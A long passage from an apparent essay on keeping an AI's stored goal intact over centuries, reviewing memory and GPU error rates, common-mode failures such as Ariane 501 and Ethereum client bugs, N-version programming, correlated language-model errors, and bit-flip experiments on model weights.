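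Cassini's engineers regarded the errors as a nuisance, but the errors disrupted Gravity Probe B. In 33 of its roughly 38 multiple-bit upsets, the computers did not run the affected part of the memory before the operators could react. Its computers still rebooted five times, twice because a computer ran a corrupted instruction and three times because of a safety rule that restarted a computer if three or more bad words turned up within 0.3 seconds, whatever those words were for. The disruptions required thousands of hours of work and caused the loss of up to 11 days of data, about 3% of the total the satellite could have collected.

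Designers can make correlated flips harmless by storing each bit of a word on a different chip. One particle normally affects only one chip, so even if it corrupts the whole chip, each word has at most one error. Data loss then requires two independent strikes between scrubs, so its rate is proportional to the square of the strike rate.

Using a stronger code alone helps much less. On a small British satellite, UoSAT-12, the builders replaced a Reed–Solomon code that repaired one wrong byte per block with one that repaired two. Uncorrectable errors fell twentyfold, from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰ per bit per day. If the flips had been independent, errors should have fallen more than ten-thousandfold at XTE's 1996 flip rate with a scrub every few hours. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have come from flips that shared a cause.

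### When a whole block goes wrong

A particle can also hit the circuits that control a memory chip and cause errors at hundreds or thousands of addresses at once. Rewriting the data doesn't always fix the fault, and the operator may have to reset the chip or switch it off and on.

This happened on the Hubble Space Telescope, which carried a 12-gigabit recorder with 1,440 DRAM chips. Before the flight, engineers saw the fault when they bombarded the chips with heavy ions. They then tested three chips with protons, which Hubble would meet far more often, saw no fault, and dismissed the problem. Ladbury and colleagues note that three chips were too few to represent all 1,440. After the fault appeared in orbit, engineers tested 100 chips with protons and reproduced it at about the rate Hubble had recorded. *Anatomy of an in-flight anomaly*, the paper on the investigation, says that the fault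 is rare enough to require a large sample. The recorder's Reed–Solomon code, which could repair ten wrong bytes in a block, recovered all the data.

Block faults have become more important as memory cells have shrunk, because radiation hits smaller cells less often, while the control circuits haven't become safer at the same pace. In space, DRAM from 2002 to 2012 flipped only 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹¹ times per bit per day. At that rate, two terabytes of AI weights would suffer between 2 and 160 flips a day. On NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, 14 events caused 90% of the corrupted words in the first three years, so a designer who planned only for single flips would have overlooked the cause of most of the damage.

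Error-correction hardware can also corrupt data. Soon after NASA launched the two Van Allen Probes into the radiation belts in August 2012, their recorders began to suffer upsets. The error-correcting code was sound and could repair them, but *Software controlled memory scrubbing for the Van Allen Probes Solid State Recorder* (2014) describes how data became corrupted anyway. The investigators traced the damage to a subtle design defect in the hardware and reproduced it on the ground, and the operators uploaded new software to control the scrubbing instead. Taylor's proof about faulty memories covers parts that fail at random, but a design defect makes every part built to that design fail in the same circumstances.

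### The two Voyagers

NASA launched Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 in 1977, and both have had memory faults at distances where a radio signal takes many hours to arrive. In April 2010, Voyager 2 began returning scientific data in a pattern that nobody could decode. NASA's engineers commanded the probe to send a full readout of the memory in the computer that formats its data. They found one bit that had changed from 0 to 1, and reproduced the garbled pattern on a computer on Earth by flipping the same bit. In May they sent a command to reset the bit, and readable data resumed after about a month of data had been lost. The engineers could make the repair because they knew what the memory should contain.

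Voyager 1 had a worse fault in the same type of computer. In November 2023 it stopped sending readable data, and NASA found that a failed chip had corrupted about 3% of the computer's memory, including part of its program. The agency said that a particle might have struck the chip, or that it might have worn out after 46 years. No free space was large enough to hold all the lost code, so in April 2024 engineers began dividing it into pieces, storing them in different places, and correcting the references between them. The first usable engineering data in five months then arrived, and by June all four working instruments were sending scientific data again.

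Scrubbing would have repaired the flip on Voyager 2 within minutes, but it cannot repair a dead chip. Someone has to replace the chip, or rewrite the program to work around the damage if there is spare memory.

### Memory errors in data centres

Google's engineers recorded memory errors across most of the company's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, by Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, reports 25,000 to 70,000 errors per megabit per billion hours of operation. That is 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ errors per bit per day, about 40 to 110 times the rate Finnveden assumed for his petabyte.

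This is also far more than NASA's figure for similar memory in space, even though there is much less radiation on the ground. NASA's figure counts flips caused by particles, which strike nearly at random, whereas Schroeder and colleagues conclude that most of the errors they counted came from permanently damaged parts, which repeatedly give the wrong value. Machines in their study averaged more than 22,000 correctable errors a year, but two thirds had none, and the median among the rest was 277. The worst fifth of the memory modules that had errors produced more than 94% of the errors.

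The table compares the records, with the reported counts for Cluster, XTE, Gravity Probe B, the lunar orbiter and Google converted into a common unit.

| Record | Memory | Flips per bit per day | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cluster, 2001–2011 | SRAM in space | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Monitored bits only |
| XTE, July 1996 | SRAM in space | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | Average at 573 km |
| Gravity Probe B, 2004–2005 | Same SRAM chip as XTE | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | Single flips, rough average |
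| XTE, July 2002 | SRAM in space | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | Average at 520 km |
| Google servers, 2006–2008 | DRAM on the ground | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | All errors, including repeats from damaged parts |
| Finnveden's assumption | RAM | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Figure from a programmers' forum |
| Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter | DRAM in space | 5.8 × 10⁻¹² | Single flips, without block faults |
| NASA review, 2002–2012 | DRAM in space | 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹¹ | Single flips, without block faults |

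Finnveden's assumption is thus a little pessimistic for random flips in modern DRAM. His method would have worked even with the old SRAM in XTE. At that memory's 1996 flip rate, with daily scrubbing and independent flips, nine copies would keep the expected number of wrong bits in a petabyte below 0.01 after a billion years.

The records give much less support to the assumption that errors are independent. In Google's servers, a memory module that had one correctable error had at least one more in the same month over 85% of the time. An uncorrectable error was 27 to 431 times as likely in a month with correctable errors as in a month without, depending on the type of machine. About 1.3% of machines had an uncorrectable error each year. When one occurred, Google shut the machine down at once and replaced the module, which turns possible corruption into a visible failure that other copies can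 cover.

Some of Google's machines used an error-correcting code that could survive the complete failure of one memory chip. Two types of machine without this stronger code had uncorrectable errors in about 0.25% to 0.28% of their memory modules a year, compared with 0.05% to 0.08% for two types that had it. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that the code explains the gap. But it can't be the whole explanation, because another type with the stronger code had the highest rate, 0.39%.

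Disks corrupt data as well. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises a 2007 study in which CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, wrote about 97 petabytes in six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted. That is about one byte in 800 million, or roughly 2,500 wrong bytes in a two-terabyte file of weights. The storage company NetApp followed 1.53 million disk drives for 41 months and found more than 400,000 blocks of data that did not match their checksums. The hardware that manages the drives missed 30,000 of these, which were found only during scrubbing. Anyone who stores weights on disks therefore needs a separate fingerprint, even if the drives have their own error correction.

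### Processors that calculate wrongly

If a processor gets a multiplication wrong, the machine computes the check bits from the wrong result, and the memory preserves the mistake. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes this for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. When a particle strikes the multiplying circuits and flips a bit in a sum, the GPU writes the wrong sum to its protected memory without raising an alarm.

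Hidden chip defects can also cause such silent data corruption, and on the ground they seem to be the more common cause. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Meta's research puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for upsets from cosmic rays. These summary figures have no stated time period, so they support only a rough comparison.

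The best recent evidence comes from training large language models, which keeps thousands of GPUs busy for weeks. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites reports from two companies. Meta blamed silent data corruption for six interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built a detector that checks for silent corruptions during training. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, report that it found 18 silent corruptions and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one corruption per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Meta's figure works out to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but Meta counted only corruptions that interrupted the run, so the rates are consistent.

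All the corruptions that Lei and colleagues found came from permanent faults that recurred on the same GPU, but they were still hard to reproduce. On one faulty GPU, only one of 50 runs of the same small training program gave a different result. The fault also depended on the numbers the GPU was multiplying, so a GPU could pass a standard test and then fail in real work.

In *SDCs in the Wild*, a second ByteDance team (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the company's clusters and found that generic tests missed more than 60% of such devices. When the researchers replayed the workload that had exposed each fault, some GPUs gave wrong results every time and others only once in about 100 million replays. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that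 heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. If so, replicas installed on the same day and used equally heavily would tend to develop faults around the same time.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. Only about 1% of the silent corruptions produced an infinite or undefined number, which software can easily detect. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events changed just one bit, so a code that repairs only single flips could not have corrected most of them, even if it had covered the calculation.

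Zheng and colleagues use replication to find defective GPUs. When they suspect a fault, they split the cluster into two replicas, feed both the same data, and compare fingerprints of the intermediate results. The first mismatch narrows the search to a small group of GPUs. They then replay the same step on that group and on a healthy one to find the defective chip. This takes less computation than von Neumann's majority vote, which needs three replicas throughout.

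Like Castro and Liskov's replicas, these have to be deterministic, so the team fixed the random numbers and the order in which the GPUs combined their results. The team measured no slowdown from this, but comparing fingerprints slowed training by about 3%. Lei and colleagues' detector, which relies partly on calculations that training already does twice, added 0.86% overhead. An institution that ran its AI for centuries could accept either overhead.

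### AI chips in orbit

Several companies want to run AI in space, where solar power is nearly continuous. The first tests are subject to the problems of both satellites and data centres. *Space-CIM* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA H100, a GPU common in data centres, has trained a small language model in orbit, but the paper gives no error rates.

Google has tested its AI chip, the Trillium TPU, in a proton beam. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) estimate that a chip with substantial shielding would receive 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year in their proposed low orbit. One chip took 15,000 rad, a hundred years' worth at that rate, without any permanent failure from the accumulated dose. Its large stacked memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the dose expected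 over a five-year mission.

Silent errors came much sooner, about one for every 17 rad when the chip ran a typical language model. In orbit that would be one every 41 days per chip, or about 24 a day in a cluster of 1,000 chips. ByteDance's GPUs on the ground had one for every 222 years of operation, so the orbital rate would be roughly 2,000 times higher, though the chips and the methods of detection differ. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the orbital rate, about one error in three million answers, is probably acceptable for running a model, but they want more study before anyone trains one in orbit.

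Most of the silent errors came from the calculating circuits and the small SRAM beside them, which the main memory's error-correcting codes do not protect. *Thinking Inside the Box* exposed TPUs to neutrons, protons and heavy ions, in doses equal to more than 1,000 years in space, and found that a fault typically corrupts a rectangular block of the results rather than a single bit. Repeating the calculation on another chip and comparing the results would still reveal the error, since a second particle is very unlikely to cause the same damage there.

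The main memory of AI chips is made of stacked layers. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) argues that stacking makes a single particle more likely to flip a cluster of neighbouring bits, as happened on Cassini. The argument is plausible, but the paper raises it as a concern and does not measure the effect in orbit.

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends layered protection, with error-correcting codes and scrubbing for memory, replicas for critical calculations, and checks on outputs. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 to test its hardware in orbit. The satellites will be exposed to the heavy nuclei of galactic cosmic rays, which caused the largest clusters of bit flips on earlier spacecraft and which Google's proton beam did not contain.

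## Cases in which redundant systems failed together

Wider spacing between the bits of each word would have protected Cassini's data, but spacing does not help when every unit has the same design mistake. Engineers have seen such common-mode failures in rockets, spacecraft and computer networks, and they matter a great deal for an AI that its guardians preserve as identical copies.

### Ariane 501

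The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute after launch on its first flight (flight 501) on 4 June 1996. Its guidance depended on an inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two, with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a back-up. According to the official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), the back-up shut down first and the active unit followed one data cycle (about 72 milliseconds) later.

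Both had tried to convert the same quantity, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one that cannot hold a number above 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed much more slowly early in its flight. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow, but they protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

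The calculation was needed only to align the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for a while afterward so that a brief hold in the countdown would not force a 45-minute realignment. Ariane 5 had no use for this feature, but its engineers kept it because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

After the overflow, each unit reported a failure and stopped, as its specification required. The main computer read the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered sideways into the airflow and broke apart.

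Lions and colleagues trace the shutdown rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. If a random fault strikes one unit, it makes sense for that unit to stop and let the back-up take over. Here the rule switched off two healthy units, so redundancy did some harm by making a shutdown look safe. A third identical unit and a majority vote would not have saved the rocket. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* proposes, among other measures, that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best estimate.

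The inquiry also found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault, but the unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. An AI that guarded a goal for thousands of years would often face situations nobody had tested, and identical replicas would all mishandle the same ones.

### Space Shuttle mission STS-124

Voting can also go wrong when every replica works. Four computers on the Space Shuttle did the same work and compared results. On 13 May 2008, while technicians were loading fuel for mission STS-124, computer 4 received data that did not match the others'. NASASpaceflight's *STS-124* (2008) reports that the others voted it out, as programmed, and that the same happened to computer 2 three seconds later. The countdown had to stop. During troubleshooting, the last two computers also disagreed, so no two of the four agreed.

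None of the four computers was faulty. NASA's *Test Stories* traces the problem to a cracked diode in a unit that passed data to all of them. The crack weakened some of the pulses that carried the bits. Whether a computer could still read them depended on the sensitivity of its receiver, which varied with manufacture, temperature and voltage. Computer 4 probably had the least sensitive receiver. As the crack widened, the others began to miss bits too.

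This was a Byzantine fault, although no component was malicious, because one broken part effectively sent different messages to different computers. The vote removed healthy computers and left the broken part in place. NASA concludes that the four computers could have tolerated the fault if engineers had designed the fault-handling software correctly. In the method of Lamport and colleagues, the computers would first have exchanged what they had received and then all used the same data.

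NASA had seen a similar failure in a laboratory decades earlier. A technician fitted the wrong resistors at the end of a data cable, and reflected signals caused two computers to disagree with the other two, a tie that a majority vote could not settle.

In tests of TTP/C, a communication system designed for cars, researchers bombarded a controller chip with heavy ions, which flipped bits in it. Some of the flips made the chip send messages slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted these messages and chips with slower clocks rejected them, so the network split into two groups that stopped communicating with each other. Chips in the smaller group were supposed to stop transmitting, but when the faulty chip was in the larger group, it stayed active and could keep dividing the network until the whole system failed.

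### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*N-version programming* is one remedy for shared design mistakes. Several people write the program separately, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority's answer. Voting among programs works as well as voting among chips only if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of that assumption.

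Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers were students at two universities on opposite sides of the United States. Each wrote a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

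The programs were good. On average each failed in 0.07% of the cases, and six never failed. Knight and Leveson used each program's measured failure rate as its probability of failing in any one case. From these rates they calculated *P*, the probability that at least two programs fail in the same case if failures are independent. In *n* cases, the number of joint failures *K* should then be close to *nP*, and the statistic

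*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*))

gives the distance between the two in standard deviations. Here *nP* is about 126 and the standard deviation is about 11. The programs had 1,255 joint failures, so *z* was 100.5. A value above 2.33 would be enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The gap is even larger for failures that involved more than two programs. The last column below follows from the programs' individual failure rates.

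| Programs that failed in the same case | Cases observed | Cases expected if failures were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 551 | about 126 |
| 3 | 343 | about 0.5 |
| 4 or more | 361 | about 0.001 |

Students who had never met made the same mistakes. Four of them checked whether two angles were equal by comparing their cosines, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. When testing whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot one of the possible arrangements. About half the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

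One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others. If 1% of cases are hard, and each program fails in 7% of the hard cases and none of the rest, then each program fails in 0.07% of all cases. Two programs fail together in 0.0049% of cases, a hundred times more often than two independent programs with the same failure rate. This can happen even if the programmers didn't copy from each other or make the same mistake.

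Voting still reduced failures, from 0.07% of cases for a single program to about 0.004% on average for a system of three. If the programs had failed independently, the three-program systems would have failed in only about 0.0001% of cases, more than 30 times less often than they did.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the main proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used a casual classroom process, tested the programs too little, and chosen a problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment, in which teams wrote six versions of a program in six languages and removed 82 faults before acceptance. Only one pair of these faults was identical.

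In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average program failed in 27% of cases. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They pointed out that the six-language experiment used a 64-page specification that prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams less freedom to differ.

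Their best evidence came from a later NASA-led study in which one of the critics took part. It ran 20 programs, written at four universities, on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. The study's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains why the success of spare hardware does not simply carry over to software. Hardware parts often wear out independently, but nothing guarantees that design faults will be independent.

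Knight and Leveson were right about independence. The critics had a better point about realism, since all the programs were short and written by students. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs and did not show that N-version programming was useless. Almost twenty years later, Cai, Lyu (who had been one of the critics) and Vouk still called the correlation between faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005).

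### Ethereum's client programs

Ethereum, a public blockchain, uses N-version programming on a large scale. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions to which computers add one *block* at a time by consensus. Ethereum's operators, called validators, deposit money as a guarantee of good behaviour and vote on new blocks. The network treats part of the record as final once validators holding two thirds of the deposits have voted for it. Validators run programs called *clients*, which separate teams have written from a common specification, so a bug in one client need not affect the others.

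On 24 February 2025, shortly after developers installed the Pectra upgrade on Holesky, an Ethereum test network, someone proposed a block that broke the rules. Three clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, accepted it because they had the wrong address for the contract that collects validators' deposits. Two less popular clients, Erigon and Reth, rejected it. EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* reports that some clients used an address of all zeros and others used the main network's address, but clients with either mistake accepted the block.

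The teams had worked separately but shared a specification. ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* reports that the Besu team found the relevant document gave an address only for the main network. Operators' choices made matters worse. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* reports that the team behind Lodestar, another client, ran Geth on all its Holesky validators, so all of them followed the faulty majority.

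Developers found the cause within an hour and quickly released a fix, but validators holding more than two thirds of the deposits had already backed the invalid block. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that healthy machines then had trouble too, because Ethereum's clients ignore any chain that does not build on the latest checkpoint with two-thirds support. This rule normally stops a minority from rewriting the record, but on Holesky it locked machines onto the invalid chain. These included machines running Lighthouse, the client Seri-Levi's team develops, and the team had to add a command that let operators make their machines ignore a particular block.

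Validators who had voted for the wrong chain also risked losing part of their deposits if they switched sides. Ethereum gradually reduces the deposits of validators who do not take part, and according to *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology*, this took about three weeks to restore a two-thirds majority on the correct chain. The vote did more harm than a simple failure would have, because it gave the error the network's official backing.

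The main network had a milder failure on 4 December 2025, when a bug exhausted the resources of nearly all the machines running a client called Prysm. Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm, reports in *Mainnet postmortems* that validators missed 248 of the 1,344 opportunities to add a block over about four and a half hours, and that participation fell as low as 75%. Data Always (2025), in *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*, notes that the network still kept finalising blocks. Client diversity limited the failure, because most validators used other clients.

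Offchain Labs gives two thresholds that explain the different outcomes. If a bug silences a client with more than a third of the network, the other clients can't reach the two thirds needed to finalise blocks. If a client with more than two thirds wrongly accepts a block, the network can make the error final. A shared bug can also exceed the limit that the 3*f* + 1 bound sets on faulty replicas, because it makes every replica that contains it faulty at once. Replicas with identical weights are like a client with 100% of the network.

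Diversity can also erode without anyone intending it. After the Prysm failure, Offchain Labs warned that Lighthouse might have more than 56% of the network by 12 December.

The clients also fail in different circumstances. In May 2023 a flood of outdated votes overwhelmed Prysm and a client called Teku, and the main network twice stopped finalising blocks, the second time for about an hour. Lighthouse kept running because it discarded those votes. Prysm kept track of them so that it could choose the right chain if the network ever split badly. Offchain Labs concedes that Lighthouse's method worked better on that occasion, but thinks it would have caused trouble in a real split.

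### Mistakes that language models share

*Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) observes that interest in N-version programming is growing again because language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. The gain in reliability depends on how often the models make the same mistakes, which also affects whether several AI systems could guard a goal by checking each other.

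*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures.

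Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Some of this agreement may come from flaws in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong together for giving the right answer, and a badly worded question can mislead them all. Multiple-choice tests are also weak evidence of what a system pursues. Still, Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes although they had learned from different teachers, and language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes too.

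Shared errors can make voting much less effective. Suppose that each of three models gives a wrong ruling in 10% of cases. If they err independently, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If half of each model's errors come from causes that mislead all three in the same way, the majority is wrong in about 5.8% of cases, and adding more such models could not reduce this below 5%. If the models are identical copies that receive the same input and calculate identically, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, as often as a single copy.

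Identical copies protect against a bit flip or a defective chip, but an attacker who found wording that misled one copy could use it to mislead all of them.

### Different minds and one goal

An institution could reduce the risk of shared failures by training several AI systems separately and letting them vote. It would have to give up some of the exactness that makes digital copying attractive, because no known training method gives two different systems exactly the same goal.

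When two Ethereum programs disagree, developers can check them against a written specification. A bug report on 27 February 2025 contained three test cases for a cryptographic calculation. Nethermind passed all three, but Geth passed only the first. *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025) describes how developers checked the cases against the specification and confirmed the fault in Geth within about 20 minutes of starting work on it. Comparing the programs exposed the error, and the specification showed which program was wrong. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing a mind because no document can state a complex goal in full, so if two such minds disagreed, their guardians would have no specification to check them against.

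An institution could instead use different minds only as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and any difference between them turned the signals red. The original AI could make all the rulings, while a differently trained one could suspend any of them until people or other systems had investigated. The original goal would still guide the rulings, and the second mind would need only to notice gross departures from it. This works when stopping is safe, as it usually is for a train. Ariane 5 could not stop in mid-air, and an institution under attack might not be able to wait either. The alarm would also miss any flaw that both minds had.

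An institution that prefers a vote can still avoid a goal that drifts from one generation to the next. It could train seven different minds at the start, store the weights of each with error correction, and replace any damaged copy with an exact one. All the differences between the minds would then date from the founding, and the panel would be as easy to copy exactly as a single mind.

However, the institution would preserve the panel's majority opinion, which might not be a coherent goal. Suppose a panel of three minds must decide whether copies of human minds may vote in elections. The first thinks that such copies are persons and that all persons may vote, so it says yes. The second agrees that they are persons but denies that all persons may vote, so it says no. The third thinks that all persons may vote but denies that the copies are persons, so it says no. A majority then believes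 that the copies are persons, and a majority believes that all persons may vote, yet a majority also denies the copies the vote. The founders would have to decide in advance which of these majorities counts, and that rule would become part of what they preserve.

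## Experiments on AI models: flipped bits, unrepeatable outputs and goal drift

Counts from spacecraft and data centres show how often bits flip, but not how a flipped bit affects an AI system. To find that out, researchers deliberately flip bits in a model's weights and test it again. Other experiments leave the weights unchanged and test whether a model gives the same answer twice and whether it sticks to a goal over a long task.

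### One flipped bit in a weight

Computers usually store weights in a binary form of scientific notation. In the 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold an *exponent*, which sets the power of two, and 23 hold the digits. The number 0.01 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁷. The computer adds 127 to the exponent, −7, and stores the result, 120, as 01111000. If the first of those eight bits flips, the stored exponent rises by 128 and the weight becomes 1.28 × 2¹²¹, or about 3.4 × 10³⁶. If the last of the 23 digit bits flips instead, the weight changes by about 10⁻⁹.

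Flipping the other exponent bits does less harm. Flipping one of the three final 0s multiplies the weight by 2, 4 or 16. Flipping one of the four 1s divides it by at least 256, which practically deletes the weight, but a network with billions of weights can usually lose one without much harm.

Developers often use shorter formats to save memory. The table shows what the worst possible flip does to 0.01 in four common formats. An 8-bit integer format stores each weight as a whole number of equal steps, and the last row assumes the largest weight is 0.5.

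| Format | Exponent bits | 0.01 after the worst flip | Share of bits that can do this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit float | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | 1 in 32 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | 1 in 16 |
| float16 | 5 | 655 | 1 in 16 |
| 8-bit integer | none | −0.49 | 1 in 8 |

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) ranked these formats by how well language models recovered from flips. Integers did best, followed by float16, 32-bit floats and bfloat16. The table suggests that integers did best because a flip in an 8-bit integer can't make a weight much larger than the largest ones the network already has. It also suggests that bfloat16 did worst because a flip can enlarge a weight as much as in the 32-bit format, and a random flip is twice as likely to hit the bit that causes this.

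### Random flips in language models

Huang and his co-authors tested three open models from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google, with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, on 13 tests of reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming. In each trial they flipped one random bit, either in a stored float16 weight or in an intermediate result, and they ran ten trials per question. When the flipped bit was in a weight and present from the moment the model began reading the question, average accuracy fell by 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the test, with the largest drop on a programming test.

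These averages combine many harmless flips with a few very damaging ones. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, random flips in intermediate results lowered the score of Microsoft's Phi model from 84.0% to 82.7%. Always flipping the top exponent bit lowered it by 21 points. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, which would lower the average by about 1.3 points, so this one position can account for the whole loss. The scores for single positions are noisy, however, since flips at some other positions gave scores well above the fault-free 84%.

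Two flips in the same weight did more damage than one. Averaged over all 13 tests, Phi scored 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flipped bit and 61.9% with two. Double flips matter more than single flips in memory with a Hamming code, because the code repairs single flips.

Much larger numbers of flips can also be harmless. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million weights stored as 8-bit integers. Each trial flipped three bits in every 10,000, or up to 300,000 bits. In most trials the model predicted text about as well as before, but in 26 (5.2%) its predictions collapsed. The researchers then replayed the flips from some of these 26 trials one at a time and found single bits that could wreck the model on their own.

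At the flip rate Finnveden assumed for his petabyte, an unscrubbed file would take about 55,000 years to reach that level of damage. Networks in integer formats therefore look far more resistant to flipped bits than an ordinary computer program, which one wrong bit can easily crash. But the model was tiny by current standards, and the 5.2% applies to one flip rate in one model.

Deliberately chosen flips do far more damage than random ones.

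For an institution guarding a goal, the worrying flip is one that changes what the system pursues but leaves everything else working. Neither study tested for that, because both measured skill. Their results fit the expectation in *AGI and Lock-in* that faults tend to be obvious, since the flips that mattered often caused gross errors. There were odd exceptions, such as DeepSeek's model sometimes switching from English to Chinese after a fault, which a score for correct answers doesn't describe well.

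A fault can also stay hidden because the model rarely uses the damaged part. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, only some blocks of weights, called experts, run for any given input. Flips in the weights lowered the BoolQ score of Microsoft's mixture-of-experts version of Phi by 1.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the ordinary version. Huang and colleagues explain that only 20% to 30% of the experts were active in their tests, so faults in the others had no effect. Those faults remain, however, and would take effect when a question used the damaged expert. A guardian that ruled on constitutional crises once a century might have such a fault in the weights it used for them. A test on everyday questions would probably miss the fault, but comparing the loaded weights with a stored fingerprint would reveal it.

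Huang and colleagues also tested replication by having the model produce the first word of its answer twice and comparing the results. This caught 82% of the harmful faults in the calculation and increased the time to the first word by 3.4%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the model's working record of the question. Both attempts then relied on the same bad record and produced the same wrong word, which is a common-mode failure within a single answer.

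### Why the same weights can give different text

A model with intact weights may still answer the same question differently at different times, even if an operator makes it always choose the most likely next *token* (a word or part of a word).

Rounding causes the unrepeatable outputs. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order of the additions changes the result, and a language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

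*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that outputs vary mostly because servers process many users' requests together in a *batch*. The GPU groups its additions differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the order of the additions and can change the result. Two people who send the same question a minute apart can therefore get different answers because the number of other users has changed. The paper argues that a common explanation, that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause. In one check, a GPU ran the same multiplication 1,000 times and produced the same bits every time.

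The company prompted Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always selecting the most likely next token. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

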